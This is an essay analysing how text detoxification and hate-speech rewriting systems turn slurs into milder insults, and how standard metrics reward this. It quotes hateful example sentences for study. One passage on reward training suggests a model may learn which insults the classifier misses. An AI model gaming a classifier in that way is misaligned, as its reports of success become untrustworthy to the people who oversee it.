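Some evidence also suggests that slurs do harm even when the speaker means none. Petrova (2026), in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*, describes research on homophobic language that gay people have reclaimed. Hearing it made some heterosexual listeners less sensitive to ordinary hate speech and worsened the mood of gay listeners. If the word itself can do this, removing it has some value even if the rest of the sentence is still demeaning.

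### Systems that aim for less hate

Masud and colleagues deliberately set a lower target than detoxification. Their task, which they call hate speech normalization, is to weaken the hatred in a post without necessarily removing it. The rewritten post must keep the original meaning and score lower for hate intensity on a scale from 1 to 10. In practice, their system takes posts that score above 5 and tries to bring them down to 5 or less.

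It does this in steps. One model predicts the intensity of the post, and another marks the phrases that carry the hatred. A third model paraphrases those phrases, and the intensity model scores the result. During training, the paraphrasing model receives a reward of

R = τ − φ(t′)

so a rewrite that scores 3 earns +2 and one that scores 8 earns −3. A rewrite that is still moderately hateful can earn a positive reward.

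On this scale, a rewrite that turns an overt insult into an implicit one is an improvement by definition, whether or not the target is any better off. Posts that promote hate crime or violence score 8 to 10, and those that consist mainly of racist or sexist terms or claim superiority score 6 or 7. Offensive hashtags score 4 or 5, while dark humour and implicit hateful terms score 1 to 3.

This allows rewrites that are still hostile, as the training examples show. Annotators rewrote a demand that an immigrant "should be hung or shot" (score 8) as "This immigrant should be punished" (score 4). In another example, the reference rewrite removes an ethnic insult and the word "filthy" but keeps "No native should be allowed to speak to any European", which contains no abusive word but still demands segregation.

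The system lowered the ratings people gave. Twenty annotators rated its outputs at 4.08 on average, compared with 7.7 for the original posts, though they could see the original's score, which may have influenced them. When 25 other participants typed in 100 hateful sentences of their own, the outputs averaged 3.24. Masud and colleagues also ran three hate detectors on the outputs, and the detectors' average confidence that a text was hateful fell by 0.03, 0.26 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. These averages cover only pairs in which the detector still classified both versions as hateful, so they leave out every rewrite that escaped detection.

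Agarwal, Chen and Sastry (2023), in *HateRephrase*, gave the task to large language models. Their prompts asked for a non-hateful version with the same meaning or, if that was impossible, a less hateful one. Two annotators rated 30 outputs from each of four sources on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which source each output came from.

| Source of the rewrite | Reduction in hate | Relevance to the original |
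|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.47 | 4.60 |
| Human-written references from Masud and colleagues | 3.50 | 4.30 |
| BART-ParaDetox, a model trained for detoxification | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| LLaMA-2-chat | 1.46 | 2.90 |

GPT-3.5 is now an old model and 30 outputs is a small sample, but its rewrites reduced the hate more than the human references did, and the annotators also found them more relevant to the original. So a less hateful rewrite doesn't always have to be less faithful, and a builder shouldn't assume that a milder insult is the best available result.

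When the detoxification model made a euphemistic substitution, changing "islamic menace" to "islamic threat", Agarwal and colleagues counted it as a failure to reduce the hate. Their prompts are less strict. The examples of "non-hate speech" they gave the language models include "We let in some muslims who commit crimes" and a sentence about Muslims who "are invading us and trying to control our countries". Both are an improvement because they accuse only some Muslims, but the second still describes immigrants or their descendants as invaders.

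*HCDIR* (2023) detects hateful comments, finds the words and phrases that most influenced the detector's decision, and uses them to reduce the hatred in the text. Such a method depends on its detector, so a demeaning claim in ordinary words could survive if the detector gives those words little weight.

The best argument for partial reduction is that people may be more willing to accept it. Masud and colleagues worry that asking someone to remove all the hatred from a post at once may backfire, and that banned users move to platforms with fewer rules. A milder version could be a first step, and would give the platform time to see whether the person's behaviour improves. They cite a Twitter experiment in which people prompted to reconsider an offensive tweet went on to post fewer offensive tweets than a control group. The prompts had no significant effect on how much people took part in inoffensive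 conversations. These results are encouraging for prompts, but Twitter left people to find their own wording, so the experiment doesn't show that offering a ready-made milder insult would help.

### The objection from censorship and misrepresentation

A stronger argument for milder rewrites than the gain in civility is that they can preserve the author's opinion. People are entitled to low opinions of others, and to express many of them. A system that removes the opinion along with the rude words changes the substance of what the author said. The people who lose most from this may be the ones that moderation should help. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* points out that minorities and marginalised communities often use online platforms for political dissent, and that detoxification could silence them. An angry post about discrimination can contain as much contempt as a post that discriminates,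 so a system that removes all contempt would weaken both.

Rewriting can also attribute to an author views they don't hold. One of the test sentences in *HateRephrase* compares Islam to a cult, accuses it of making people commit terrible crimes and says that the country should not accept it. Given a short instruction and no examples, GPT-3.5 turned this into a plea for tolerance, ending with "we should strive for understanding and acceptance in our multicultural society". Anyone who reads that under the author's name will believe the author holds the opposite view. This would particularly mislead Muslim readers, who have a practical interest in knowing which of their neighbours want them gone. On this view, a milder insult is the honest choice, because it removes the abuse and leaves the hostility visible. Masud and colleagues applied a similar principle in their evaluation, telling annotators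 to give the lowest score for meaning to any rewrite that reversed the author's position.

I would not dismiss this argument, but it proves less than it seems to.

A milder insult also misrepresents the author, since it makes them look more moderate than they are and attributes to them a word they didn't choose. When Agarwal and colleagues added examples to the prompt, GPT-3.5 rewrote the demand to reject Islam as "There are concerns about its acceptance in our country." This replaces the author's hostility with a concern attributed to no one, which sounds more reasonable and is harder to answer.

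The system can also block a post instead of rewriting it. Blocking restricts the author's speech, but it doesn't attribute to them anything they didn't say, and they can try again in their own words. A defender of rewriting could reply that blocking is harsher, because people can at least read a softened post. That is a fair point only if the author has seen the softened wording and agreed to it.

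### Acceptance rules for four uses

A milder insult should be compared with the other rewrites the system could produce, not only with the original, since almost anything is better than a slur. A system that can produce "The new tenants are lazy undesirables" can also produce "The new tenants are lazy", which is shorter, no less faithful to the complaint and less demeaning. If removing the contempt would leave nothing of the sentence, the alternative is not to rewrite it. The choice depends on what readers would otherwise see and whose words they will take the rewrite to be.

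#### A suggestion the author can decline

Users read a suggestion before posting it, so there is little risk of misrepresenting them. A milder version replaces something worse if the platform would have published the original, but if the platform would have blocked it, the user learns from the suggestion how to get a demeaning message past the filter.

The system should offer a rewrite only if it has added no demeaning expression and the platform would accept the same sentence from someone who typed it unaided. The writer's own mild insults can stay, because the writer is responsible for them. If removing the slur leaves only contempt, the system should explain the problem and let the writer choose the wording.

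Someone who favours gradual change might object that authors who would have accepted a milder insult such as "undesirables" will reject a clean suggestion and post the slur. A platform can test this without writing any insults itself, by giving some authors clean suggestions and others only an explanation, then comparing what they post.

#### An automatic edit published under the author's name

When the author has no say in the edit, readers will still hold them responsible for the result. The system should therefore publish the edited message only if it preserves the author's claim and attitude to the target and meets the platform's standards. Otherwise, the system should return the message to the author.

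Rewriting "Hurry tf up!" as "Hurry up!" preserves the author's attitude and meets the platform's standards. No rewrite can do both when the point of a sentence is contempt for a group and the platform forbids such contempt, because removing the contempt changes the author's attitude. Automatic editing is therefore suitable for profanity but not for most slurs. Telling readers that the system has rephrased a message helps, but they can't tell from a general notice whether the system removed a swear word or a racist opinion.

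#### A chatbot's own reply

The censorship objection is weak for a chatbot's draft reply, because the reply has no human author whose opinion the system must preserve. The company that runs the chatbot is responsible for what the chatbot tells customers. The system should reject any reply that is still harmful, including one with polite stereotypes or condescension, and generate a new one that keeps the facts the user asked for.

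Quotation is an exception. If a user asks what a politician said about immigrants, a softened version would mislead the user about the politician. The chatbot should attribute the words clearly and mask the slur.

#### Training data for another model

One bad rewrite in a training set can influence many later outputs. If 2% of the rewrites in a set of a million sentence pairs replaced a slur with a milder insult, the next model would be trained on 20,000 examples that present the milder insult as a correct answer. These pairs can be discarded with little loss, because no author is waiting for the sentences to be published.

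The rule is never to label a demeaning sentence as inoffensive. When a rewrite is still demeaning, a builder can discard the pair, correct the rewrite, or keep it with an accurate label such as "milder but still demeaning" and use it to train a classifier to recognise such sentences. Access to the data also needs care. Masud and colleagues did not publish their collection of hateful posts and milder versions, because people could misuse the milder versions without platforms knowing, but they offered it to researchers on request.

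#### The rules applied to the running example

The source is again the invented sentence "The new tenants are lazy [slur]s." The table assumes a platform that forbids contempt for ethnic groups but allows ordinary rudeness.

| Use | "lazy undesirables" | "lazy immigrants" | "The new tenants are lazy" | "skip their share of the cleaning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | reject | reject | accept | accept only if the author confirms it |
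| Automatic edit | reject | reject | reject and return the message | reject and return the message |
| Chatbot's reply | reject | reject | reject | accept only if the facts support it |
| Training pair | reject | reject | accept | reject |

Whether "The new tenants are lazy" is an acceptable rewrite depends on how it is used. If the system suggests it, the author can keep the complaint and drop the slur. If the system made the edit automatically, it would hide the author's contempt for immigrants from the tenants and everyone else. If a chatbot said it in a reply, the company would be insulting people it knows nothing about. If the rewrite is used in a training pair, it trains a model to remove a slur without replacing it with another insult.

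## How rewriting systems arrive at milder insults

A milder insult can lower a toxicity score while staying close to the original sentence, so a system may produce one even though nobody intended it to. How this can happen depends on whether the system swaps single words, paraphrases whole sentences, imitates human rewrites or follows written instructions. Large language models have taken over the task, so systems from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. But researchers still use some of the older training data, and the older systems are simple enough to follow step by step.

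### Word replacement

CondBERT, which Dale and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the sentence and changes only its offensive words. It uses BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from the words around them. The procedure has four steps:

1. A simple classifier learns to tell toxic sentences from neutral ones by the words in them. The weight it gives each word becomes that word's toxicity score.
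2. The system sets a threshold for the sentence and marks every word that scores above it.
3. BERT suggests substitutes for each marked word, which can be several words long. BERT can still see the original word, which helps it keep the meaning.
4. The system ranks the substitutes. It penalises those with a positive toxicity score and prefers those whose embedding, a list of numbers reflecting how people use a word, is similar to the original word's.

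For a sentence whose words score s₁, …, sₙ, the threshold is

t = max(0.2, max(s₁, …, sₙ) / 2)

This formula keeps the system from marking too many words or none, but it lets some insults through. Suppose, with invented scores, that the slur in "The new tenants are lazy [slur]s" scores 0.90, "lazy" scores 0.40 and the other words score close to zero. Then t = max(0.2, 0.45) = 0.45, so CondBERT replaces the slur and leaves "lazy" in place. In "The new tenants are lazy", the highest score is 0.40, so t = 0.20 and CondBERT would replace "lazy". The slur raises the threshold above the milder insult's score, and a slur with a higher score leaves more words unchanged. This is residual harm but not euphemistic substitution, because "lazy" was already in the source.

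Euphemistic substitution can happen when CondBERT picks a replacement word. Dale and colleagues tested what each part of the system contributed by removing it. In the table, accuracy is the share of outputs that a toxicity classifier labelled non-toxic.

| Version of CondBERT | Accuracy | Similarity to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Without the toxicity penalty | 0.57 | 0.79 |
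| Without ranking by similarity | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| With the original words hidden from BERT | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Without the penalty, BERT often filled the gap with another toxic word, apparently because the rest of the sentence made one likely. The penalty removes overt insults from the candidates but leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so a contemptuous noun is still a natural continuation after "The new tenants are lazy". One such noun, "undesirables", would probably have a low toxicity score. Ranking by similarity made no difference to similarity in the test, though it might seem to add to the problem, since people use "undesirables" in some of the same contexts as the slur.

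Many of CondBERT's bad substitutes were close to antonyms rather than milder insults: "selfish" became "misunderstood", "racists" became "politicians" and "r\*tarded" became "beautiful". Fewer than 40% of its outputs preserved the meaning. But one listed mistake, changing "wh\*re" to "sweetheart", does look like a milder insult, because a stranger who calls a woman "sweetheart" in an angry message is talking down to her.

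Hahn, Ruiter and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Profanity and Hate Speech in Social Media with Semantic Subspaces*, tried to subtract the profanity from German words. They started from pairs such as an obscene insult for a man and "Mann" ("man"), and worked out how the embeddings of the profane words differed from those of the neutral ones. For a new profane word with embedding w, they subtracted the profane part S and rescaled the result:

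ŵ = (w − S) / ‖w − S‖

The substitute is the word whose embedding is closest to ŵ. Four people rated the profanity of the words from 1 to 10. The average rating was 6.1 for the original words and 1.9 for the substitutes.

Hahn and colleagues describe the substitutes as still negative but not profane, which would make many of them euphemistic. Of their five printed examples, only the replacement of the German for "sh\*t" with "schrecklich" ("horrible") fits this description. The first choice for each of the other four was "man" or "woman", probably because the starting pairs matched insults with neutral nouns like these. But the second choice for "b\*tch" was the German for "African woman", so a system that used it would add an ethnic origin absent from the source.

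*Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* chose words by context instead of by fixed scores. Its system, MaRCo, combines a base language model with two further-trained copies: an "expert" that learned from a million non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" that learned from 100,000 overtly toxic ones. The system hides each word of the sentence in turn and compares what the two copies predict in its place. If their predictions differ by more than 1.2 times the average for the sentence, the system treats the word as possibly toxic. It then writes a new sentence, choosing each word from the probabilities

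P = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻)

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores that the base model, the expert and the anti-expert give to each possible next word, and softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. The numbers α₁ and α₂ set how much influence the expert and anti-expert have. The base model receives the whole original sentence and tends to reproduce it, while the expert and anti-expert receive it with the suspect words hidden. A word therefore scores high if it fits the original and is unlikely in an overtly toxic comment, as is the case for many milder insults.

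In the example that introduces MaRCo, the system changes "Just talk like a white person" to "Just talk like a good person", and the paper says this eliminates the racial bias. The new sentence doesn't mention race, but it still implies that the listener's normal way of speaking is inferior. It could even be more insulting, because it now suggests that good people don't talk like that.

### Guided paraphrase

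Dale and colleagues' other system, ParaGeDi, writes a new sentence instead of editing the old one. It combines a paraphraser with a model of toxic and non-toxic style:

P(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x, c) ∝ P_LM(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x) · P_D(c | yₜ, y₍<ₜ₎)

The system scores each possible next word by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the paraphraser's probability for that word, given the original sentence and the words written so far. The second is the style model's estimate that the text is non-toxic if that word comes next. Only the paraphraser receives the original sentence, so the style model has no information about whom the original insulted or how.

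Dale and colleagues illustrate this with a complaint that an article was "complete trash". After "the article was a whole", the paraphraser gives "trash" a probability of 0.05 and "mess" 0.03. The words have the same probabilities in toxic text, but 0.01 and 0.06 in non-toxic text. Multiplying the paraphraser's probability for each word by the ratio of its non-toxic to its toxic probability gives 0.05 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.01 for "trash" and 0.03 × 0.06/0.03 = 0.06 for "mess". The system therefore chooses "mess", which is a good result because the sentence still criticises the article.

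The same calculation can go wrong when the original word is a slur. In this invented example, the system is choosing the last word of "The new tenants are lazy …":

| Next word | Paraphraser | Style model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [slur]s | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| undesirables | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| people | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

The system picks "undesirables" because the style model scores it as almost as safe as "people", and the paraphraser scores it as much closer to the original. A developer can give the style model more influence by raising its score to a power. With a power of 10, the product falls to about 0.021 for "undesirables" and 0.030 for "people", so the system picks "people". This works only if the style model scores "people" as safer, because equal scores stay equal when raised to the same power.

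Giving the style model more influence also makes the output less similar to the source. When Dale and colleagues removed the style model's extra influence from ParaGeDi, similarity rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.56. They also limited how far the style model could raise a word's probability, so that the system would delete toxic words more readily than it added polite ones. Without that limit, accuracy reached 0.99, but similarity dropped to 0.35 and the system added content that was not in the source.

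Neither ParaGeDi nor CondBERT was reliable. Dale and colleagues had annotators examine the rewrites of 200 sentences, and called a rewrite perfect if all three of its annotators gave it top marks for style, meaning and fluency. Only 20% of ParaGeDi's rewrites and 14% of CondBERT's were perfect. The main cause of failure was distorted meaning, as when ParaGeDi turned "stop behaving like fascist thugs" into "Stop looking at fascism", so the remaining rewrites can't be assumed to be milder insults.

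*Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* prints rewrites of the same sentences by all three systems. Some are shortened here.

| Source | MaRCo | ParaGeDi | CondBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… valid to say that black people are inferior" | "… some people are wrong" | "… the Black is a minority" | "… many of these people are inferior" |
| "I just don't like gays …" | "I just don't like the idea …" | "I just don't like the Gays." | "i just don't like them …" |
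| "There's so many black people around." | "There's so many people around." | "I've been living here for a long time." | "there's so many other nice people around." |

CondBERT's first two rewrites hide the target but keep the hostility. "Many of these people are inferior" is still a claim about a group, and anyone reading it in a conversation would probably know which group. MaRCo's rewrites are less hostile, but its first two also replace the author's opinion with a different one. When people compared pairs of rewrites, they judged MaRCo's less toxic than CondBERT's 2.2 times as often as the reverse. Because they only compared the two systems, a MaRCo rewrite could be judged less toxic and still be demeaning.

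### Learning from pairs of sentences

A system that learns from parallel data imitates its examples, including any milder insults in them. Dale and colleagues looked for suitable pairs in ParaNMT, a collection of 50 million English sentences with paraphrases from machine translation of Czech. They kept 500,000 pairs that were similar in meaning and length and in which a toxicity classifier scored one sentence at least 50 percentage points higher than the other.

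A manual check of a random sample suggested that about 50% of the pairs were valid examples of detoxification. Around 10% weren't paraphrases, and in the remaining 40% the sentences were either both toxic or both safe. Dale and colleagues don't say how many pairs were both toxic, though these are the ones that could teach a system to replace one insult with another.

Some of the printed examples show a different problem, in which the classifier rates the less respectful wording as less toxic. It gave "Maine was very short on black people back then" a toxicity score of 0.96, and "there wasn't much black in Maine then" a score of 0.15. A system trained on this pair would learn to replace "black people" with "black". In another pair, about someone who doesn't want a child to inherit their fatal genetic disorder, the original scored 0.95 and a paraphrase that says "breed kids" scored 0.04.

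Ruiter, Kleinbauer and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Social Media Content for Self-Supervised Style Transfer*, built a system called 3ST that finds its own sentence pairs as it trains. It matches sentences from a set of toxic comments with similar ones from a neutral set, and learns to turn the toxic sentences into the neutral ones. To make the two sets more distinct, the researchers required every toxic sentence to contain at least one word from a list of slurs and every neutral sentence to contain none. A contemptuous word that wasn't on the list could therefore remain in the neutral set and appear in the sentences the system learns to produce.

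Pairs written by people avoid some of these errors. ParaDetox, a 2022 collection of about 11,000 English pairs, relied on crowd workers. According to *Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), each rewrite had to be non-toxic and keep the original meaning. A worker who counted contempt as part of the meaning might replace a slur with a milder insult and believe they had followed the instructions.

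Systems trained on ParaDetox stay closer to the source than the human writers did. On the 671 test sentences, a classifier accepted 95.5% of the human rewrites, and their average similarity to the source was 0.77. BART, a language model that Yu and colleagues trained on the full set of pairs, had a lower acceptance rate of 87.2% but a higher similarity of 0.87. It had probably learned to change as little as possible, which works well when deleting a swear word is enough but less well when the whole sentence is contemptuous.

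The instructions for ToxiRewriteCN, a more recent Chinese collection of 1,556 examples, show both the appeal and the danger of preserving tone. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted rewrites that kept the original writer's anger or dissatisfaction. A language model wrote first drafts, instructed to replace vulgar or toxic expressions with more civil ones while keeping the emotional tone. Annotators accepted 482 drafts, corrected 1,085 and discarded 2,856 examples as too toxic.

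An agent who reads an overly polite complaint about a late parcel may not realise how serious it is. In a comparison of 100 pairs of rewrites, annotators preferred the version that kept the tone in 79 cases and the more polite version in 21. But if the source contains a slur, the instruction "more civil, with the same emotional tone" comes close to describing a milder insult. Wang and colleagues excluded hate speech and attacks on identity groups as unsuitable for rewriting. A developer who copied the instruction without this exclusion would be asking for euphemistic substitution.

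### Prompts and demonstrations

A large language model can rewrite a sentence without special training, so the prompt has to specify the task. In their main prompt, Yu and colleagues ask for a version without insults, bias, derogatory language and much else, while "preserving the original viewpoint and emotional tone". When that viewpoint is contempt, the model can't meet both requirements, and a polite insult is an obvious compromise.

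Demonstrations, the worked examples in a prompt, can encourage the same compromise. One of Yu and colleagues' demonstrations takes the complaint that the Catholic Church is more welcoming to an unrepentant serial rapist than to a married gay person and rewrites it as "The church is full of unrighteous people". The original harshly criticises how an institution treats people. The rewrite uses less offensive words but condemns the church's members instead, which makes its meaning more contemptuous. Another demonstration changes "you bigots and native trashing racists" to "some racists", which keeps one of the insults.

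Yu and colleagues apparently used this prompt only to compare models given five demonstrations and no extra training, so its flaws don't explain how their own system behaves. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of any one demonstration. For example, Llama 3.1 refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 test sentences, and Yu and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. Agarwal and colleagues provide better evidence that demonstrations matter in general. When they added examples, GPT-3.5's output changed from a plea for tolerance to a vague statement of "concerns".

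In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) used a prompt that leads towards condescension. It specifies positive language that "focuses on growth and potential rather than criticism". In its first demonstration, students who are "lazy and don't want to work" become students who "may benefit from additional motivation and support". In the second, a man who "is weak and can't handle anything" becomes one who "is working on building his resilience".

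A teacher could say the first sentence sincerely, and some students do need support. As a rewrite, though, it keeps the claim that the students lack motivation and presents it as concern for them. The second adds the claim that the man was working on something, which the source doesn't say. The same approach might turn the running example into "The new tenants may benefit from additional motivation" (an invented output). This would get the label for pity or condescension, and the tenants would find it harder to object to than "lazy".

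Zhang and colleagues then used such rewrites to train the models that had written them. The process works as follows:

1. The model continues a prompt, usually one containing implicit hate speech.
2. If a word from a list of warning signs appears, the model checks whether the text is toxic.
3. If it decides that the text is toxic, it rewrites the text using the demonstrations above.
4. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely.

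"Lazy" was among the top five warning signs for all four models in the study. "May benefit from additional motivation" contains no such word, so it wouldn't trigger a check. Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, also rated at most 0.02% of the rewrites toxic. That is good evidence that the overt abuse was gone, but much weaker evidence that the condescension was, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure condescension separately.

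### Rewards for passing a classifier

Instead of showing a model correct rewrites, a builder can let it try several and reward the best. Yu and colleagues did this after a first stage of training on ParaDetox. For a source sentence s and a rewrite o, the reward was

R(s, o) = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is inoffensive, Sim is the rewrite's similarity in meaning to the source, and λ sets their relative weight. The model writes several versions of the same sentence, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

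The following scores for the running example are invented, with λ = 1:

| Rewrite | NonToxic | Sim | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lazy [slur]s" (unchanged) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| "lazy undesirables" | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.73 |
| "The new tenants are lazy" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| "skip their share of the cleaning" | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.54 |

The average reward is about 1.51, so training would discourage the unchanged slur and encourage the other three versions, "lazy undesirables" most of all. That version scores highest because the classifier hardly penalises the milder insult, while the similarity score rewards it for keeping the contempt. Doubling λ to 2 would put "The new tenants are lazy" just ahead, at 2.60 against 2.58. But if the classifier gave both sentences the same score, the milder insult would score higher at any value of λ.

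Yu and colleagues trained their reward classifier on ParaDetox's training set. If the human rewrites served as its non-toxic examples, as seems likely, any milder insults among them would have trained it to classify similar insults as non-toxic. Before the first stage of training, Yu and colleagues also discarded pairs of source and rewrite with a similarity below 0.5. This removes unrelated rewrites, but it could also favor milder insults, because a rewrite that drops the contempt is more likely to be discarded than one that softens it.

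The trained version of Llama 3.1 passed the test classifier 96.0% of the time, slightly more often than the human rewrites. Its output was also closer to the source, with an average similarity of 0.82 against 0.77 for the human rewrites. These figures could mean that the system became very good at detoxification, or that it learned which insults the classifier misses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their system handles implicit toxicity poorly, and they mainly blame a lack of implicit examples in the training data. The reward probably contributes too, since it doesn't increase when the system removes contempt that the classifier can't detect.

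A rewriting system can also use a classifier to decide when to stop. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to the 2025 PAN competition that does this. The system marks offensive words using a word list, rewrites the sentence, and rewrites it again only if a classifier puts the probability of toxicity above 0.5. A milder insult that scores 0.4 would therefore reach the user without a second rewrite. The second rewrite sometimes made the output worse, producing "Please be kind" regardless of what the source said.

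### What researchers have counted

Few researchers have examined errors by hand, and their categories don't match euphemistic substitution. Ruiter and colleagues checked 3ST's rewrites of 100 sentences and found that 39% were adequate and 14% still contained toxic content the system had failed to remove. The 14% figure is the closest the early research comes to a rate of residual harm, but the printed example, "Dear Hipster Jackass- Go to Bend", isn't a substitution because 3ST returned it unchanged.

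3ST reversed the author's opinion in another 14% of the sentences, as when "Trump's a liar" became "Trump's a good man". It mixed invented content with words from the source in 23%.

Some rewrites counted as successes may also be harmful. Ruiter and colleagues marked "Says the guy on perpetual welfare" as an adequate rewrite of "Says the idiot on perpetual welfare". "Guy" is neutral, but the rewrite dismisses someone's opinion because they receive welfare, as clearly as the original does.

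Lai-Lopez and colleagues give a clearer example of a rewrite that makes the vocabulary more polite but keeps the demeaning act. Their system replaced "boobs" with "breasts" in "Tell me how big your boobs are and I'll stop" and changed nothing else. The recipient still faces a sexual demand backed by pressure. They suggest "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop" as a better rewrite, but that keeps the pressure too. They discuss the example under "over-detoxification", although the system removed too little.

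In another example from Lai-Lopez and colleagues, "Worthless scum like you" became "People like you can't keep vandalizing it", which is still hostile and adds an accusation. The system also rewrote "You're an idiot" as "You're wrong", which they reasonably count as a success because it replaces contempt with disagreement. They don't report how often each kind of error occurred. For each language other than English, they examined 20 outputs in machine translation, without native speakers, so they may have missed insults that depend on connotation.

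The largest comparison of language models on this question is Wang and colleagues' test of 17 models on ToxiRewriteCN. They measured both the share of marked toxic words that each model removed and the share of rewritten sentences that a classifier judged non-toxic. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Toxic words removed | Sentences judged non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 88.2% |
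| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.3% | 80.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 94.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.4% | 68.4% |

The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro is consistent with the model replacing insults with milder ones. But Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models keep more of the author's emotional intensity, which the classifier then labels toxic, rightly or wrongly. We can't tell how many sentences were euphemistic and how many were simply angry without reading them. The collection excludes attacks on identity groups, so these results don't show what the models do with slurs.

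All the models had more trouble when the offence was disguised or depended on context. Some of the Chinese sentences conveyed an insult with an emoji, and others with a homophone, a word that sounds like the offensive one but is written differently. On both kinds, accuracy fell sharply and more rewrites remained toxic. The models did worst on dialogues with several turns, where a harmless-looking reply can be an insult because of what came before it. The classifier accepted 96.6% of GPT-4o's rewrites of single sentences, but fewer than 56% of its rewrites of these dialogues. The samples are small (roughly 50 examples with emoji, 40 with homophones and 35 dialogues), so the size of the drop is uncertain.

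No published study appears to measure how often a detoxification system replaces an insult with a milder one. In the 2026 research, Zhang and colleagues count outputs above a toxicity threshold, and the models they tested date from 2024. Park's category of "insufficient mitigation" can't be used to calculate a rate because it also includes sentences where the system only deleted a swear word.

The rate for current models is therefore unknown, and it isn't clear whether it has risen or fallen. A stronger model is better at recognising that "undesirables" is an insult, but it is also better at preserving meaning, and so less likely to make mistakes like changing "racists" to "politicians". If its instructions say to keep the author's viewpoint and tone, its ability to preserve meaning could make milder insults more common.

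## Why standard scores count milder insults as successes

The usual detoxification scores don't count a milder insult as an error. A rewrite scores well if a toxicity classifier accepts it, it stays close to the source, and it resembles a rewrite a person wrote. A rewrite such as "The new tenants are lazy undesirables" can do well on all three.

### How PAN scores a rewrite

In its 2024 competition, PAN compared each output with the toxic source and with a reference, which is a person's rewrite of the same sentence. For a source x, an output y and a reference r, the scores are:

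- Style accuracy, STA(y), is the probability that y is neutral according to a toxicity classifier. The classifier is a version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model.
- Similarity, SIM(x, y), estimates how close the output is to the source in meaning. A model called LaBSE turns each sentence into an embedding, and SIM is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It equals 1 when the sentences are identical.
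- Fluency, FL(y, r), is a chrF score, which measures how many short runs of characters the output shares with the reference.

The joint score J multiplies these three numbers for each sentence and averages the products over all n sentences:

J = (1/n) · Σ STA(yᵢ) · SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) · FL(yᵢ, rᵢ)

Only STA measures offence, and its classifier receives only the output, so it can't detect that "undesirables" has replaced a slur. FL's name is misleading, because a perfectly fluent sentence scores low if its wording differs from the reference.

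Other researchers use the same abbreviations for different measurements. On its website, TextDetox describes FL as inverse perplexity, which is high when a language model can predict the text well. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes STA as the share of outputs that a classifier considers non-toxic, and fluency as the share of sentences that are grammatical or fluent. A J of 0.6 may therefore mean different things in different papers.

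### The scores applied to the running example

Suppose that the reference for "The new tenants are lazy [slur]s" is "The new tenants are lazy". The scores in this table are invented.

| Rewrite | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "lazy undesirables" | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| C: "skip their share of the cleaning" | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

Rewrite A scores twice as high as rewrite C, although A still demeans the tenants and C doesn't. Most of the gap comes from FL, which is 40% lower for C than for A. C's SIM is 24% lower, and its STA is only 10% higher. The low SIM is partly fair, since C adds a mention of cleaning that isn't in the source, but the low FL is unfair because nothing is wrong with C's English.

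A slightly better classifier wouldn't change the order. A would rank above C until its STA fell from 0.90 to about 0.45, at which point the classifier would be scoring A as more likely toxic than neutral.

A different reference can change the order, as these invented figures show. STA and SIM stay the same, and only FL varies.

| Reference | FL of A | J of A | FL of C | J of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
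| "The new tenants are lazy." | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| "The new tenants don't do their share of the cleaning." | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| "Nobody who moved in last month has swept the stairs." | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

If the reference is a full repair in similar words, C scores well above A. If it uses different words, neither rewrite shares much with it, and A again scores higher because it is closer to the source. If the reference writer had also chosen "lazy undesirables", A's FL would be 1 and its J would rise to 0.83.

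PAN's results show how much a system can gain just by staying close to the source. The organisers entered several simple methods, called baselines, for comparison. One baseline returned every toxic sentence unchanged and scored 0.287 in German. Another, which translated each sentence into English, detoxified it there and translated it back, scored only 0.233. In English, the second baseline did better, scoring 0.506 against 0.061 for the unchanged sentences.

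The final ranking relied on human judgements of 100 sentences per language, which often differed from the J scores. In English, a baseline that deleted every word on a list of toxic terms had a J of 0.447, ahead of a team called "cake" with 0.408. Human judges gave the baseline 0.47 and the team 0.91, slightly more than they gave the human references. J clearly underrated that team's rewrites, but the rankings don't show whether they contained fewer milder insults.

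### Why classifiers miss milder insults

The text that classifiers learn from is part of the explanation. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) point out in *ToxiGen* that researchers often collected toxic posts by searching for keywords, which favours posts with overt insults. By their count, only 26% of the posts in one collection of 80,000 tweets contained no profanity, and only 30% in another of about 25,000. Such collections give a classifier few examples of contempt in ordinary words, so it can do well on them by learning which words are rude.

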